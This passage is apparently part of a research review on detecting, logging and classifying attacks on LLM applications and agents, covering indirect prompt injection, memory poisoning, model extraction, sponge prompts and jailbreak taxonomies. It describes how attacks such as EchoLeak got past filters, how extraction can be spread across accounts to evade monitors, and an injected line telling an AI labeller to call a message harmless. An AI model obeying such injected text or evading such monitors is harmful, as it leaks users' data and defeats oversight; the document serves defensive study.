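Iyer and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks checked how well public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test attacks, cover the attacks in the research literature. They used a 24-cell grid that crosses their four consequences with six kinds of defence an attack can get past. For example, obfuscation gets past input filters, and indirect injection gets past the boundary between trusted and untrusted sources.

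An LLM extracted the attacks from 932 papers. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 2,521 distinct attacks, which they sorted into a taxonomy of 507 types. They wrote 106 of the types themselves, as placeholders for attacks that no paper in the collection mentions. Of the 507 types, 377 are safety bypasses and only 27 disrupt a service.

The papers named attacks inconsistently. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated method of breaking safety training, appeared under 29 names in 376 papers. Exact or approximate name matching placed fewer than 5% of the attacks in the taxonomy, and an LLM had to place the rest by meaning. Response software that looked up playbooks by attack name would have the same problem unless everyone who wrote to its database used the same names.

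The audit found large gaps in the benchmarks' coverage. HarmBench, which tests jailbreaks, covers four cells, two of them only partly, and all four are safety bypasses. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test indirect injection against agents, both cover the same two cells, hijacking and exfiltration. HarmBench shares no cells with these two, but they overlap with each other, so Iyer and colleagues' statement that the three benchmarks have no cells in common is only partly true. Together the three cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, and three more jailbreak benchmarks add none.

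No benchmark in the audit covers service disruption, although one published attack increased the number of tokens a model used 46-fold. The benchmarks also omit attacks on a model's internals, such as interfering with how it picks the next word. Some of those attacks need access that outsiders don't have, so their omission may matter less to a company that rents its model. The omission of service disruption is more worrying, because some disruption attacks need only an ordinary query. A classifier trained only on these benchmarks would have no examples of service disruption to learn from.

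The six cells are 25% of the 24 but contain about 80% of the 507 attack types, because benchmark designers have concentrated on what researchers study most. Iyer and colleagues prefer the 25% figure because using the 80% figure would confuse research attention with the importance of a threat. That's a fair objection, but weighting every cell equally is also a choice, and neither figure measures how often attacks occur in practice.

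The grid also shows how a sorting rule can hide data theft. Of the 49 types of indirect injection, 45 come under hijacking, four under service disruption and none under information exfiltration, even though EchoLeak and the email case are both indirect injections that extract data. This is probably because each type gets only one consequence, and the theft usually requires the model to misuse a tool, which counts as hijacking. That would also explain why the audit lists InjecAgent and AgentDojo as covering a cell that contains no attack types. A responder who saw the email case classified as "hijacking" would know to disable the tool but might not think to notify the people whose data had leaked.

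### What an incident report should record

People who report incidents need a taxonomy that different organisations can fill in consistently. Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024) drafted one in *Position* after asking twelve industry experts what they would want from it. *Position* argues that a report should describe the AI system, the incident and its implications, and should fit existing reporting practice and legal duties. It also argues that a report should give enough detail for readers to work out what to do, or sometimes to reproduce the incident.

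The resulting form has 30 fields, several of which correspond to the axes above. Separate fields cover the attack type, the target asset, who had access to what, the harm, and the effect on the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The form also covers which security measures were in place and whether they failed. Bieringer and colleagues don't prescribe a set of attack types. They let reporters use any established framework, and they mention ATLAS as one that tackles the problem of tagging attacks in practice.

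Bieringer and colleagues also want software to be able to read the reports. A program can easily count answers picked from a fixed list but has to interpret free text, so they recommend that organisations setting up the form keep free text to a minimum. One field on the form links an incident to related ones in other databases. In June 2024 the team surveyed nine collections of AI incidents, vulnerabilities and similar material. Seven let users export the data, and four linked to other vulnerability databases such as CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the standard catalogue of known software flaws.

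A form this long could put people off reporting. Bieringer and colleagues acknowledge this, but say they are proposing an ideal set of questions, not a minimum, and that reporters could copy some answers from the documentation that already comes with many models. Their definition of an incident also includes potential harm, so a flaw that testers find before anyone exploits it counts. This is another reason totals from different databases may not be comparable.

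A bigger problem for automated response is that the form, as they say, doesn't handle agents or systems with several models. Its question about the target asset is whether the attack targeted only the model. In the email case the answer is no, but the form has no fixed field for reporting that the memory contains a planted note. The reporter could put this in the comments, where a program might miss it.

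### Which axis informs which decision

The examples so far suggest a division that is only partly right: the component hit and the consequence would guide containment, and the attack's construction would guide the repair of whatever filter let it through.

The component attacked matters for containment, which is why CoSAI has separate playbooks for memory poisoning and retrieval poisoning. An attack's consequence is a less reliable guide. It helps if the attack is running up a bill, because software can limit the number of queries. But knowing that a file has leaked mainly helps a company decide whom to notify, and a team that waits for a consequence before containing an attack acts too late.

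Containment also depends on the route, which determines the first action in CoSAI's playbook for prompt injection. Sometimes it depends on the access too, because responders need to know which credentials an attacker has stolen to revoke them.

The idea that how an attack is constructed guides filter repair has better support. Damianakis and Psounis match each of their classes with a kind of defence. If an attacker disguised the text, for instance, the filter should decode its input before checking it. If the text imitated the system's own format, developers should mark off untrusted material more clearly. These matches come from reasoning about how the attacks work, and the paper doesn't test whether the repair stops the next attack of the same class.

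EchoLeak needed more than one repair. Part of the attack was a matter of construction, since its author wrote the instructions as if to the human recipient, which got them past a classifier that was looking for commands to an AI. But the data got out because another safeguard, which removed links from the assistant's replies, missed one way of writing an image link. Describing how the email was worded would not have revealed that flaw. In the Comet attack, the instruction was so plain that its construction offers little help with repairs. It is more useful to know that the browsing agent obeyed text from a web page. Damianakis and Psounis themselves observe that in many of the 13 incidents the trick that mattered was in the delivery.

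Some axes may also be easier to label than others, and it seems easier to agree on what a system did than on whom it hurt. When Iyer and colleagues had a second LLM reclassify 200 attacks, it agreed with the original label for the consequence 94.5% of the time, but agreed on both the consequence and which defence was bypassed only 80.5% of the time. The higher figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the attack types in the taxonomy have the same consequence. When three of Bieringer and colleagues labelled existing incidents, harm was one of the few fields on which they disagreed, and two of the three had much less experience of classifying harm.

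The table shows the decision that each axis informs most directly. It is an inference from the playbooks and incidents above.

| Axis | Response decision | In the email case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker's goal | Where else to look for damage | Search for other files sent to the same address |
| Attacker's access | Which accounts or credentials to suspend | None, since the outsider only sent an email |
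| Delivery route | What to block or remove so that the attack can't come back, and which sources to trust less | Take the message out of the assistant's reach |
| Construction | Which filter to repair, if the wording got past one | Decode incoming text before checking it |
| Stage | How far back to restore and which later activity to check | Check every session since the assistant wrote the note |
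| Component hit | What to isolate, clean or restore | Block the affected memory, then delete the note |
| Consequence | How urgently to act, whom to notify, and whether to limit queries or tools | Suspend outgoing mail and tell the people whose data was in the file |

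## What does each kind of attack leave in the monitored traffic?

Software that sorts attacks along any of these axes has to use records of what the system did, and those records can look normal throughout a successful attack. Meghnagi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who gets a customer-service chatbot to reveal another user's data. On the network, this looks like any other API call (a request from one program to another) that returned 200, the web's standard code for success. The email case would look much the same, because the assistant had permission for every step and no step produced an error.

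Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, argue that operators should monitor the whole application and expect some attacks to succeed. They reason that all substantial software has defects, and that language models also fail in ways developers can neither fully prevent nor rule out by mathematical proof. Conventional software often fails with an obvious symptom, such as a crash, but an LLM application under attack may produce output that is wrong only in context. Zhang and colleagues want an equivalent of the monitoring that security teams already run on laptops and servers. For each of 14 categories of threat, they list the routes an attack can take and the records that might reveal it.

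The position paper gives good reasons why testing and filters aren't enough, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the recommended records would reveal. Some of the signals look weak. For instance, Zhang and colleagues treat instructions in a tool's output as a strong sign of attack because tools should return data, but their own example is a tool that searches email, and ordinary emails often contain instructions.

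### What to log

Meghnagi and colleagues' minimum list is prompts, outputs, tool calls, queries to the retrieval system, and the identity of the user or program behind each interaction. Unlike CoSAI's advice, it doesn't mention changes to memory. Zhang and colleagues' list includes memory changes, the source of each retrieved passage, token counts, and updates to the model. The table combines Meghnagi and colleagues' list with Zhang and colleagues'.

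| Record | What it could tell an investigator in the email case |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt and output text | The worker asked only for a summary and received an ordinary one |
| Retrieved passages and their sources | Which message contained the instruction |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | Which file the assistant sent, and to what address |
| Memory writes and reads | When the assistant saved the note, and which later replies used it |
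| Model version and settings | Whether the behaviour began with an update |
| Token counts and running time | Whether the request used an unusual amount of computing |
| Account and session history | Whether the same thing happened before, or to anyone else |

Zhang and colleagues suggest storing hashes of retrieved passages and memory entries. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. Investigators can use it to prove that someone changed the text, but not to recover what the text said. An investigator with only the hash of the planted note would know when the note appeared but not that it listed a false contact.

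The entries also need a shared identifier. Without one, nothing connects the incoming email in one log to the outgoing file in another. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend distributed tracing, which links all the actions that belong to one task, and mention OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for it. Good records matter more here than in older kinds of investigation because an analyst can't count on reproducing the attack, since a malicious prompt that succeeds in one session may fail in the next.

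### Four units of observation

Monitoring software can examine a single request, a session, an account or the whole service, and some attacks are visible only in the larger units.

| Unit | What it covers | Attacks that may become visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | One prompt and the reply | Direct injection or a jailbreak with recognisable wording; an abnormally long output |
| Session | One conversation or task, including tool calls | Indirect injection followed by an unexpected action; a jailbreak built up over several turns |
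| Account | All of one user's sessions | Memory poisoning that does harm days later; extraction or evasion from a single account |
| Whole service | Traffic from every account | Extraction spread over many accounts; a planted document that many users retrieve |

A single request may not be enough to identify a jailbreak. According to Meghnagi and colleagues, a typical sign of one in progress is a burst of refusals followed by a request that the model completes. Someone rewording an innocent question after overcautious refusals would leave the same pattern. For retrieval poisoning, Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for a document that dominates the search results of unrelated users, although a harmless document, such as a company's holiday policy in December, might do the same.

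A detector that examines larger units of traffic has to wait longer for enough data. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) tests a behavioural detector that doesn't start scoring until the 20th tool call in a session, but it reports that runs in *AgentDojo*, the agent benchmark from the previous section, have only three to five calls. For the evaluation, the paper joined 20 to 30 tasks into sessions of about 51 calls, and the detector was still active for only 61% of the calls. The theft in the email case would have been over before the detector started scoring.

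The type of attack also affects how long an operator needs to keep logs. In Dehghantanha's survey, a prompt attack lasts for a session, a poisoned document stays in the index, and a planted note stays in memory. An operator who deletes logs after a week could still investigate most prompt attacks but might lose the record of how a note got into memory.

### Indirect injection: outside text, then an unexpected tool call

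Indirect injection typically leaves text from an outside source in the model's input, followed by a tool call that the user's request doesn't explain. The agent usually also continues the user's task. *AgentTracer* (2026) represents the log as a sequence ⟨u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, …⟩, in which each *u* is a call that serves the user's request and each *a* is a call that departs from it. The method starts from one suspicious call and works backwards, grouping calls by the intention behind them, to find where the attack entered. A responder following CoSAI's injection playbook needs to know this entry point to decide whether to suspend a session or remove a document.

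Other methods try to detect the unexpected call itself. *TraceAegis* (2025) learns rules from an agent's past harmless runs and flags runs that break them. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) checks where each argument of a call came from, such as whether the user or an email supplied an address. It labels the call "allow", "block" or "ambiguous" and sends only ambiguous calls for a further check. It instructs the agent to report these origins, so an attacker who controls the agent might be able to falsify the reports.

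*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested how much of the traffic a detector needs to read, using sessions from agents that connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. The main dataset has 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker altered a tool's input, output, or both. Zavrak scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked session above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5.

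The attacks mostly changed the content of the tool calls rather than the choice of tools, so metadata revealed little. A neural network that used only metadata (the tool's name, the length of its response and a hash of the arguments) scored 0.64. The same kind of network scored 0.917 when it used embeddings of the arguments and responses, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. A simpler classifier built from decision trees scored 0.975 with the embeddings.

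The best detector caught 92.7% of attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 7.1% of harmless ones. Attacks make up 86% of this dataset, but they would presumably be rare in a real service. If one session in a hundred were an attack, 10,000 sessions would produce about 93 correct alarms and 703 false ones.

The classifier may also have partly learned to recognise one model's style, because all the attacked sessions came from that model and the harmless ones came from eight. On a second dataset, which has shorter sessions and includes jailbreaks and indirect injections, the best AUROC was only 0.784. The neural network caught just 37% of the 57 test attacks that altered only a tool's input. Such an attack could change the address in an otherwise normal email.

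Zavrak's detector runs after a session ends, so it couldn't have stopped the file from leaving. Because it labels the session only as attacked or benign, a responder couldn't tell from its alarm which playbook to run.

A harmless request can leave the same trace as an indirect injection. Suppose the office worker says "deal with the requests in my inbox" and a client has asked for a file. The log would again show outside text followed by an outgoing file. The two cases differ in the worker's own prompt, so a monitor that records only tool calls can't distinguish them.

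### Memory poisoning: a write now and harm later

The note planted in the email case may do nothing until a later session, when the assistant looks up a trusted contact and sends a document to the attacker. In the logs, this would appear as a memory write, a gap, a memory read, and then a tool call.

Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, found that whether a monitor can detect a memory read before the harmful action depends on how the agent accesses its memory. In all 289 successful attacks where the agent could obtain the attacker's text only through a logged tool call, a memory read came before the theft. Leong admits that this is nearly true by definition, since an agent can't use an address it hasn't looked up.

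In many systems, the surrounding software searches the memory and adds relevant notes to the prompt, so there is no tool call for a monitor to record. Leong tested a version of MINJA, one of the memory attacks in CoSAI's playbooks, on this design and on one where the agent reads memory with a tool. The read appeared in the traffic in all 80 successful attacks when the agent used a tool and in none of 141 when the software inserted the notes. Leong treats this comparison as only suggestive because the trials covered few distinct scenarios. OpenTelemetry can already record such retrievals as separate events, which would make them visible to a monitor.

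Even with complete logs, the pattern is a poor trigger for an alarm. An assistant that looks up a supplier's address and sends an invoice leaves the same trace as one that follows a planted note. The pattern appeared in 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless sessions, depending on which of 13 models was tested. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of alarms would be correct. Leong tried flagging messages to outside recipients instead, but this flagged all 129 legitimate business emails in the test. Requiring both signals still flagged 45% of them.

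An earlier version of Leong's paper recommended using the pattern as a first filter, but the current version withdraws that advice. The same records could still help after something else raises an alarm. Zhang and colleagues propose tagging each reply with the memory entries it used. A responder could then find the entry behind a harmful reply and every other reply that relied on it.

### Extraction and evasion: patterns across many queries

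A query sent to copy a model may be an ordinary question, so detectors look for patterns across many queries. An early example, PRADA (2019), protected classifiers by measuring the distances between each account's queries. It raised an alarm if those distances departed from the bell-shaped distribution expected of normal use.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare whole batches of queries instead. Their detector turns a window of 1,500 incoming queries into embeddings and measures how far it differs from a sample of past harmless traffic. The measure is called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For two samples X and Y,

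MMD² = mean *k*(*x*, *x′*) + mean *k*(*y*, *y′*) − 2 × mean *k*(*x*, *y*),

where *k* is the similarity of two queries. The first two terms are the average similarity within each sample, and the last is twice the average similarity between them. If both samples come from the same kind of traffic, the terms roughly cancel out. If the incoming queries resemble each other more than they resemble the usual traffic, the score rises. The detector sets its threshold by comparing harmless samples with each other, so it needs no examples of attacks.

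Liu and colleagues tested 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones. The detector flagged 0.3% of harmless windows and every window containing only attack queries. It flagged 93.7% of windows when attackers sent 10% of the queries, and 59% when they sent 5%. Their adaptation of PRADA to text flagged 7.3% of harmless windows but only 77.8% of windows containing only attack queries.

The low false-alarm rate may not carry over to a live service. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the MMD test, with a target of 1% false alarms, produced 11.6% on real chat traffic. Liu and colleagues drew their harmless test windows from the same datasets as their reference sample, whereas real users change topics from week to week.

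Attackers trying to evade a classifier or filter leave many slightly altered copies of one input in the traffic. Blacklight, published in 2022, was an early detector for such attacks on image classifiers. It stored a compact fingerprint of each query and flagged queries that nearly matched earlier ones. This pattern doesn't prove an attack, because someone retouching a photograph and uploading it after each change would produce a similar series. It also doesn't identify the type of attack on its own. Zhang and colleagues list runs of nearly identical prompts as a sign of both extraction and attempts to recover private training data.

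### Resource exhaustion: long outputs and high costs

Resource exhaustion is easier to spot because the harm appears in routine measurements. Zhang and colleagues suggest tracking tokens per request, tool calls per prompt, queue length, and each user's cost relative to tasks completed. They also recommend watching for a sharp fall in how often the system reuses stored answers, since attackers can slightly vary a repeated question to force a fresh calculation each time. Legitimate heavy use, such as an analyst asking an assistant to review five years of accounts, could also set off most of these signals.

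These measurements rise only once the system has started doing the work. *SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, January 2026) describes a defence meant to stop "sponge" prompts, which make a model compute far more than necessary, before they reach the model. The defence first compares the prompt's embedding with those of known attacks, then looks for known attack fragments inside a longer text. If neither check finds anything, another LLM judges the prompt with the help of similar examples.

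Abnormally long output matters only if an attack gets past all three checks. SHIELD then tests pieces of the prompt on an isolated copy of the model to find the part responsible, and adds that part to the database. If the attack is a new kind, SHIELD also rewrites the instructions for the LLM that does the third check. On one attack, the rewritten instructions raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by about 30 percentage points.

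The table gives F1 scores with Llama 2 as the protected model. The perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, and the harm filter is an LLM that classifies prompts as harmful or harmless.

| Attack | Text of the prompt | Perplexity filter | Harm filter | SHIELD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoDoS | Fluent | 36.51 | 87.57 | 100.00 |
| GCG-DoS | Meaningless | 96.07 | 96.86 | 99.85 |
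| RL-GOAL | Meaningless | 99.19 | 93.71 | 99.60 |
| EOGen | Mixed | 95.77 | 81.34 | 95.32 |

SHIELD clearly outperforms the perplexity filter only on fluent prompts, which look statistically normal. The filter does about as well on the other prompts and slightly better on EOGen, although Sivaroopan and colleagues write that SHIELD consistently scores highest.

The three checks take 97, 63 and 1,600 milliseconds. Sivaroopan and colleagues point out that catching an attack early avoids the slow third check. But every harmless prompt has to pass all three, which would add a delay of almost 1.8 seconds if the checks run one after another. An operator might prefer to cap the length of outputs and use SHIELD's third check only on accounts that keep reaching the cap.

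### Training-time poisoning: often no trace at all

Attackers poison training data before the system has any live traffic to monitor. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang place these attacks in the data-collection and training stages, where the defences include tracking the origin of data and scanning it for poison. Zhang and colleagues leave training-stage attacks out of their monitoring scheme.

When a poisoned model's trigger appears, perhaps months after release, the log may contain only a harmless-looking phrase and a strange answer that could equally be an ordinary mistake. Recording the model version helps a little, because an investigator can check whether the strange answers began with an update. But a legitimate update can also change a model's behaviour, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the model was poisoned.

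Systems that keep learning after release are an exception. Microsoft could have monitored the messages that corrupted Tay. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant that learns from ratings. An attacker manipulates the assistant by having automated accounts praise one overpriced provider. The fake ratings might arrive at regular intervals or mostly from one region, but a sudden wave of praise could also come from a promotion that asks satisfied customers for reviews.

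### Missing logs and privacy rules

Leong's results show that a small gap in the logs can make a whole family of attacks undetectable. A company that rents its assistant may find such gaps hard to avoid, because the supplier decides which retrievals and model changes the customer can see.

Privacy rules can create gaps too. Prompts often contain personal or confidential information, and Meghnagi and colleagues note that a log the company can't legally keep is useless in an investigation. They recommend treating these logs as sensitive archives, with strict access controls, limited retention, and masking where possible. Logging can also cause a leak. Zhang and colleagues describe a travel assistant that books a flight correctly while its monitoring system stores the customer's card number in plain text.

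If privacy rules forbid reading the content of tool calls, the metadata detector from Zavrak's experiment may be the only option, and its AUROC of 0.64 is not far above chance. Masking might be a workable compromise if it gave each address its own code and used that code every time. A monitor could then detect that the email assistant had sent a file to a new recipient, even with the address hidden.

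### Attacks spread over many accounts

An attacker can also split an extraction attack across many accounts so that none of them looks unusual. Khilar simulated this by adding 50 accounts to real traffic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Each account sent about 33 queries a week, to match a typical active user, for a total of about 1,640. At that rate, one account would take about 46 weeks to fill the 1,500-query window that Liu and colleagues used.

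Monitors that examined each account separately caught at most 1% of these campaigns. Khilar's detectors look for groups of accounts whose topics shift together and compare the most coordinated group in a week with those of past weeks. In a final test on 17 weeks of data that Khilar hadn't used to design them, three versions caught 86% to 100% of campaigns based on a public set of maths problems, with about 2% false alarms. The most robust version caught at least half of the campaigns even when the attacker mixed in ordinary questions.

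An alarm from such a detector gives a responder only a partial list of accounts to suspend. In development tests of one version, 94% to 100% of the flagged accounts belonged to the attacker, but the detector flagged only 12% to 31% of the accounts in the campaign.

The detectors respond to coordinated changes in topic, whatever the reason for them. When Khilar simulated a customer using ten accounts to test the model on a standard set of maths problems, the most robust detector raised an alarm every time. No refinement can fully solve this problem if harmless groups sometimes behave exactly like attackers. Suppose such a group appears in a fraction π of weeks, and the operator accepts false alarms in a fraction α of weeks. A detector that catches a fraction *d* of the matching attacks must also flag the harmless group a fraction *d* of the time. This causes false alarms in at least π × *d*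 of all weeks, so *d* can't exceed α/π. If harmless look-alikes appear in one week in five and the operator tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks, the detector can catch at most 5% of the matching attacks.

The simulated attackers also made up an unrealistically large share of the accounts in each window, between 14% and 50%. In a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 attackers would be 0.05%. Khilar found no detector that worked reliably when the share was 2.5% or lower.

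Hiding made campaigns less effective in these tests. Khilar trained a small model on the answers each campaign would have collected. Campaigns that escaped every detector improved the model at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign did, because the attacker ran short of questions that were both useful and typical of real users. This result comes from one small model and one maths test.

Some real attackers don't face that shortage. Khilar cites a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on a service that forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days. The service used 5,380 accounts, so each one sent about six requests a day on average. Such requests come from real users and may be indistinguishable from other traffic, in which case the provider would have to link the accounts through payment, network or device records.

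## How does software assign a type to an input, and how accurately?

After monitoring detects an attack, software assigns it a type based on the logged text and events. The software can use hand-written rules, classifiers trained on labelled examples, clustering of similar texts, or a language model given written definitions. The tests described here mostly use the text of prompt injections and jailbreaks, so it's unclear how well these methods would recognise model extraction or memory poisoning.

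### Hand-written rules

A rule pairs a label with a condition that a program can check. For the email case, a programmer could write three rules. If the suspicious text came from the mailbox, the attack is indirect. If the assistant wrote to its memory after reading the text, the affected component is the memory. If a tool then sent a file to an address that the user never gave, the consequence is a data leak. These rules use logged events rather than the attacker's wording, and they cover the axes that matter most for containment. A company that logs the source of every piece of text might need only rules like these to choose its first action.

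The catch is that something else has to establish that an attack took place, since ordinary work can satisfy all three rules.

Rules about how an attack is constructed are harder to write, because the attacker can change the wording. A scan for known attack templates, like the one that opens CoSAI's injection playbook, can fail if the attacker rephrases or encodes the template. Damianakis and Psounis wrote a test for each of the six classes in their taxonomy and have annotators apply the tests in a fixed order. Annotators decode any hidden text first, because the other tests apply to the decoded instruction. They then look for text formatted to look like the system's own, hard constraints on the reply, a role or fictional scenario, and reasons to comply. The test for instruction manipulation comes last, because every injection gives an instruction and would pass it.

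Further rules settle borderline cases. A message that claims authority through a fake system tag counts as structural spoofing, while one that makes the same claim in ordinary prose counts as social engineering. A simple pattern search can find the tag, but recognising the claim in prose requires interpreting language, which the other three methods are meant to do.

### One trained model for each type

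To train a classifier, a team collects attacks that people have labelled. For each type, the team marks the examples of that type "yes" and all the others "no", then trains a model to separate them. The software runs each new input through every model and assigns each type whose model outputs "yes", so an input can have several types or none.

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, built classifiers of this kind after training models to detect jailbreaks. They combined two public collections containing 1,483 jailbreaks and 13,735 other prompts, and created extra versions of prompts by translating them into Spanish and back and by replacing words with synonyms. Their best detector was a fine-tuned version of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Over 30 runs with different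 random splits of the data, it averaged 98.4% accuracy and missed 1.7% of the jailbreaks.

A much simpler method came close, reaching 96.5%. It weighted each word by how often it appeared in a prompt, giving less weight to words common across all prompts, and passed these weights to a set of decision trees. The result suggests that most of these jailbreaks can be recognized by their vocabulary alone. For instance, both kinds of prompt mentioned ChatGPT, but the jailbreaks also tended to mention OpenAI, perhaps because their writers were arguing with the company's rules. A detector that relies on such words might do worse once attackers avoid them. The scores may also be a little high if the random splits put a prompt in the training data and its paraphrase in the test data.

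The BERT detector would also pass some harmless prompts to the type classifiers. Its accuracy is almost equal to its recall on jailbreaks, so it must also have classified roughly 98.4% of the harmless prompts correctly. If 1% of prompts were jailbreaks, then out of 10,000 prompts it would pass on about 98 jailbreaks and 158 harmless prompts. The type classifiers could in principle output "no" for all the harmless ones, but Hawkins and colleagues trained them only to tell one type of jailbreak from another.

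The results for types are much vaguer than those for detection. Hawkins and colleagues report only that a separate BERT classifier for each type achieved more than 80% accuracy across all labels. The number of labelled examples varied enormously.

| Type of jailbreak | Labelled examples |
| --- | --- |
| Character role-play | 112 |
| Superior model | 38 |
| Simulated jailbreaking | 34 |
| Sudo mode; contrasting answers | 22 each |
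| Assumed responsibility | 12 |
| Ethical appeal | 10 |
| Gameplay | 8 |
| Text continuation; complexity | 4 each |
| Logical reasoning; program execution; contradiction | 2 each |
| Research experiment; translation | 0 each |

Accuracy is a poor measure when a type is rare, because a model can score well by never assigning it. The table contains 272 labels. If each belonged to a different prompt, a model that never assigned the program execution type would be 99.3% accurate on that type while missing both examples. Never assigning a type would score at least 86% for every type except character role-play. Some prompts have several labels, so the real figures would be somewhat lower, but a classifier could still score "above 80%" without ever recognising the rarer types.

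Precision and recall for each type would reveal this failure, but two examples are too few to measure either. If one is used for training, recall on the other can only be 0 or 1. Every count in the table is even, as expected if it includes one altered copy of each prompt, though Hawkins and colleagues don't say that it does. If it does, the classifier for program execution would have had only one original prompt to learn from.

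### Grouping by embedding

Software can group attacks without labelled examples. It turns each attack into an embedding, and an algorithm sorts the embeddings into groups of similar texts. A common algorithm, k-means, starts with a chosen number of provisional centres, assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts' embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. An analyst then reads some texts from each group and names it, and the software gives each new attack the name of the nearest group.

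Most embeddings reflect what a text is about, so two emails asking for the same file may have similar embeddings even if one imitates a system notice and the other pleads urgency. Damianakis and Psounis tried to correct this by instructing an embedding model to represent a text's rhetorical strategy instead of its topic or task. They removed the attackers' specific requests from 4,663 attack texts, sorted the remaining templates into 33 groups, and compared the groups with the technique labels.

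They measured the match by adjusted mutual information:

AMI = (*I* − *E*) / (*H* − *E*).

Here *I* is how much knowing a template's group tells you about its label, and *E* is the average value of *I* for random groups of the same sizes. *H* is the average of the information in the groups and the information in the labels, and *I* can't exceed it. A score of 0 means the groups match the labels no better than expected by chance, and 1 means they match perfectly.

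The groups scored 0.514, compared with 0.363 for the same embedding model without the instruction and 0.261 for another model. These scores are not percentages of templates labelled correctly. The groups could not match the labels perfectly, because the labels formed 631 different combinations of techniques and there were only 33 groups.

Much of the match comes from the way researchers build benchmarks. Each benchmark reuses a few techniques in its own style, so grouping the templates by source alone scores 0.40. The 33 groups did separate techniques within a benchmark, where two templates with the same techniques shared a group 47.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for templates with different techniques. But templates with the same techniques from different benchmarks shared a group only 0.2% of the time, compared with 4.8% for two templates picked at random.

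This is a serious problem for assigning types to new attacks, since a real attacker has no reason to write in a benchmark's style. The method may be better suited to grouping variants from a single campaign, so that an analyst can label one and apply that label to the rest.

### A language model that quotes its evidence

A general-purpose language model can label attacks without further training if its prompt contains the definitions. Damianakis and Psounis used Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, to label 8,663 templates. The prompt lists 34 techniques, each with a definition, some recognisable forms and a worked example. It also includes the ordered tests and the rules for borderline cases. The model reads one template at a time and returns every technique it finds, along with the words that show it. These techniques determine the template's classes.

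Asking for a quotation makes the answer easier to check, because a program can search the record for the quoted words. More than 99.5% of the quotations matched exactly. The search catches invented evidence but not misinterpretation of real evidence. In the email case, the quotation would also show an analyst where to look in a long message.

To measure accuracy, Damianakis labelled 300 templates by hand without seeing the model's labels. The model's labels matched his with a micro-F1 of 0.97 for the six classes and 0.92 for the techniques.

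| Class | What the labeller looks for | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction manipulation | A command, or an attempt to replace earlier instructions | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Structural spoofing | Text that imitates the system's own format | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Obfuscation | An instruction in encoded, reworded or translated form | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Social engineering | A reason to comply, stated in prose | 0.92 | 0.99 |
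| Scenario framing | A role, a fiction or a special mode | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Output coercion | A strict demand about the form of the reply | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Instruction manipulation inflates the overall score only slightly. The class is easy to label, because 98% of the sample belongs to it and a labeller could assign it without reading anything, but recalculating from the published counts without it still gives a micro-F1 of 0.96.

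The model usually erred by assigning too many labels, which could mislead a security team that uses the labels to decide which filter to improve. The model applied the social engineering label to 66.6% of the templates from the LLMail-Inject competition. Damianakis and Psounis lowered this figure to 59.3% to correct for the average difference between the human and machine labels in the hand-labelled sample.

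Scores for individual labels are also higher than scores for whole records. The model and Damianakis chose exactly the same classes for 87.3% of the templates, but exactly the same techniques for only 56%. Software that selected a filter repair from the exact set of techniques would therefore often choose differently from a person.

*AutoPI* (2026), a study of automated attacks on agents, applied a version of the same taxonomy to 2,485 distinct attack texts. The labeller saw only the text, not how the attack was generated. A single call scored an F1 of 0.95 on classes and 0.89 on techniques. For the 131 or so narrower sub-techniques, precision was 0.89 and recall 0.87. These scores are close to those of Damianakis and Psounis, but the three annotators that produced the reference labels also appear to have been language-model calls. If so, the scores measure how consistently a model applies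 the taxonomy, and a mistake that all three made would count as correct.

Neither result shows how well the method would work on live traffic. A monitor might receive an email thread with one malicious sentence in it, whereas Damianakis and Psounis gave the model an isolated attack with the request replaced by a placeholder. An attacker can also write instructions for the model doing the labelling, such as a line in the email telling any AI system that reads it to report the message as harmless. Damianakis and Psounis sensibly tell the model to treat each record strictly as data, but injections succeed because models don't reliably follow such instructions.

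### GPT-5 and the Italian dialogues

A test with an older model went much worse. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) asked 48 participants from a master's course in Rome to attack Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English. This produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, 185 of them successful attacks. The researchers labelled the conversations by hand, using a taxonomy of seven jailbreak families that contain narrower techniques.

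They then tested GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in 2025, on 91 of the successful attacks. They left out attacks on the system's infrastructure, such as attempts to extract a hidden word, because people can disagree about whether such a request is malicious.

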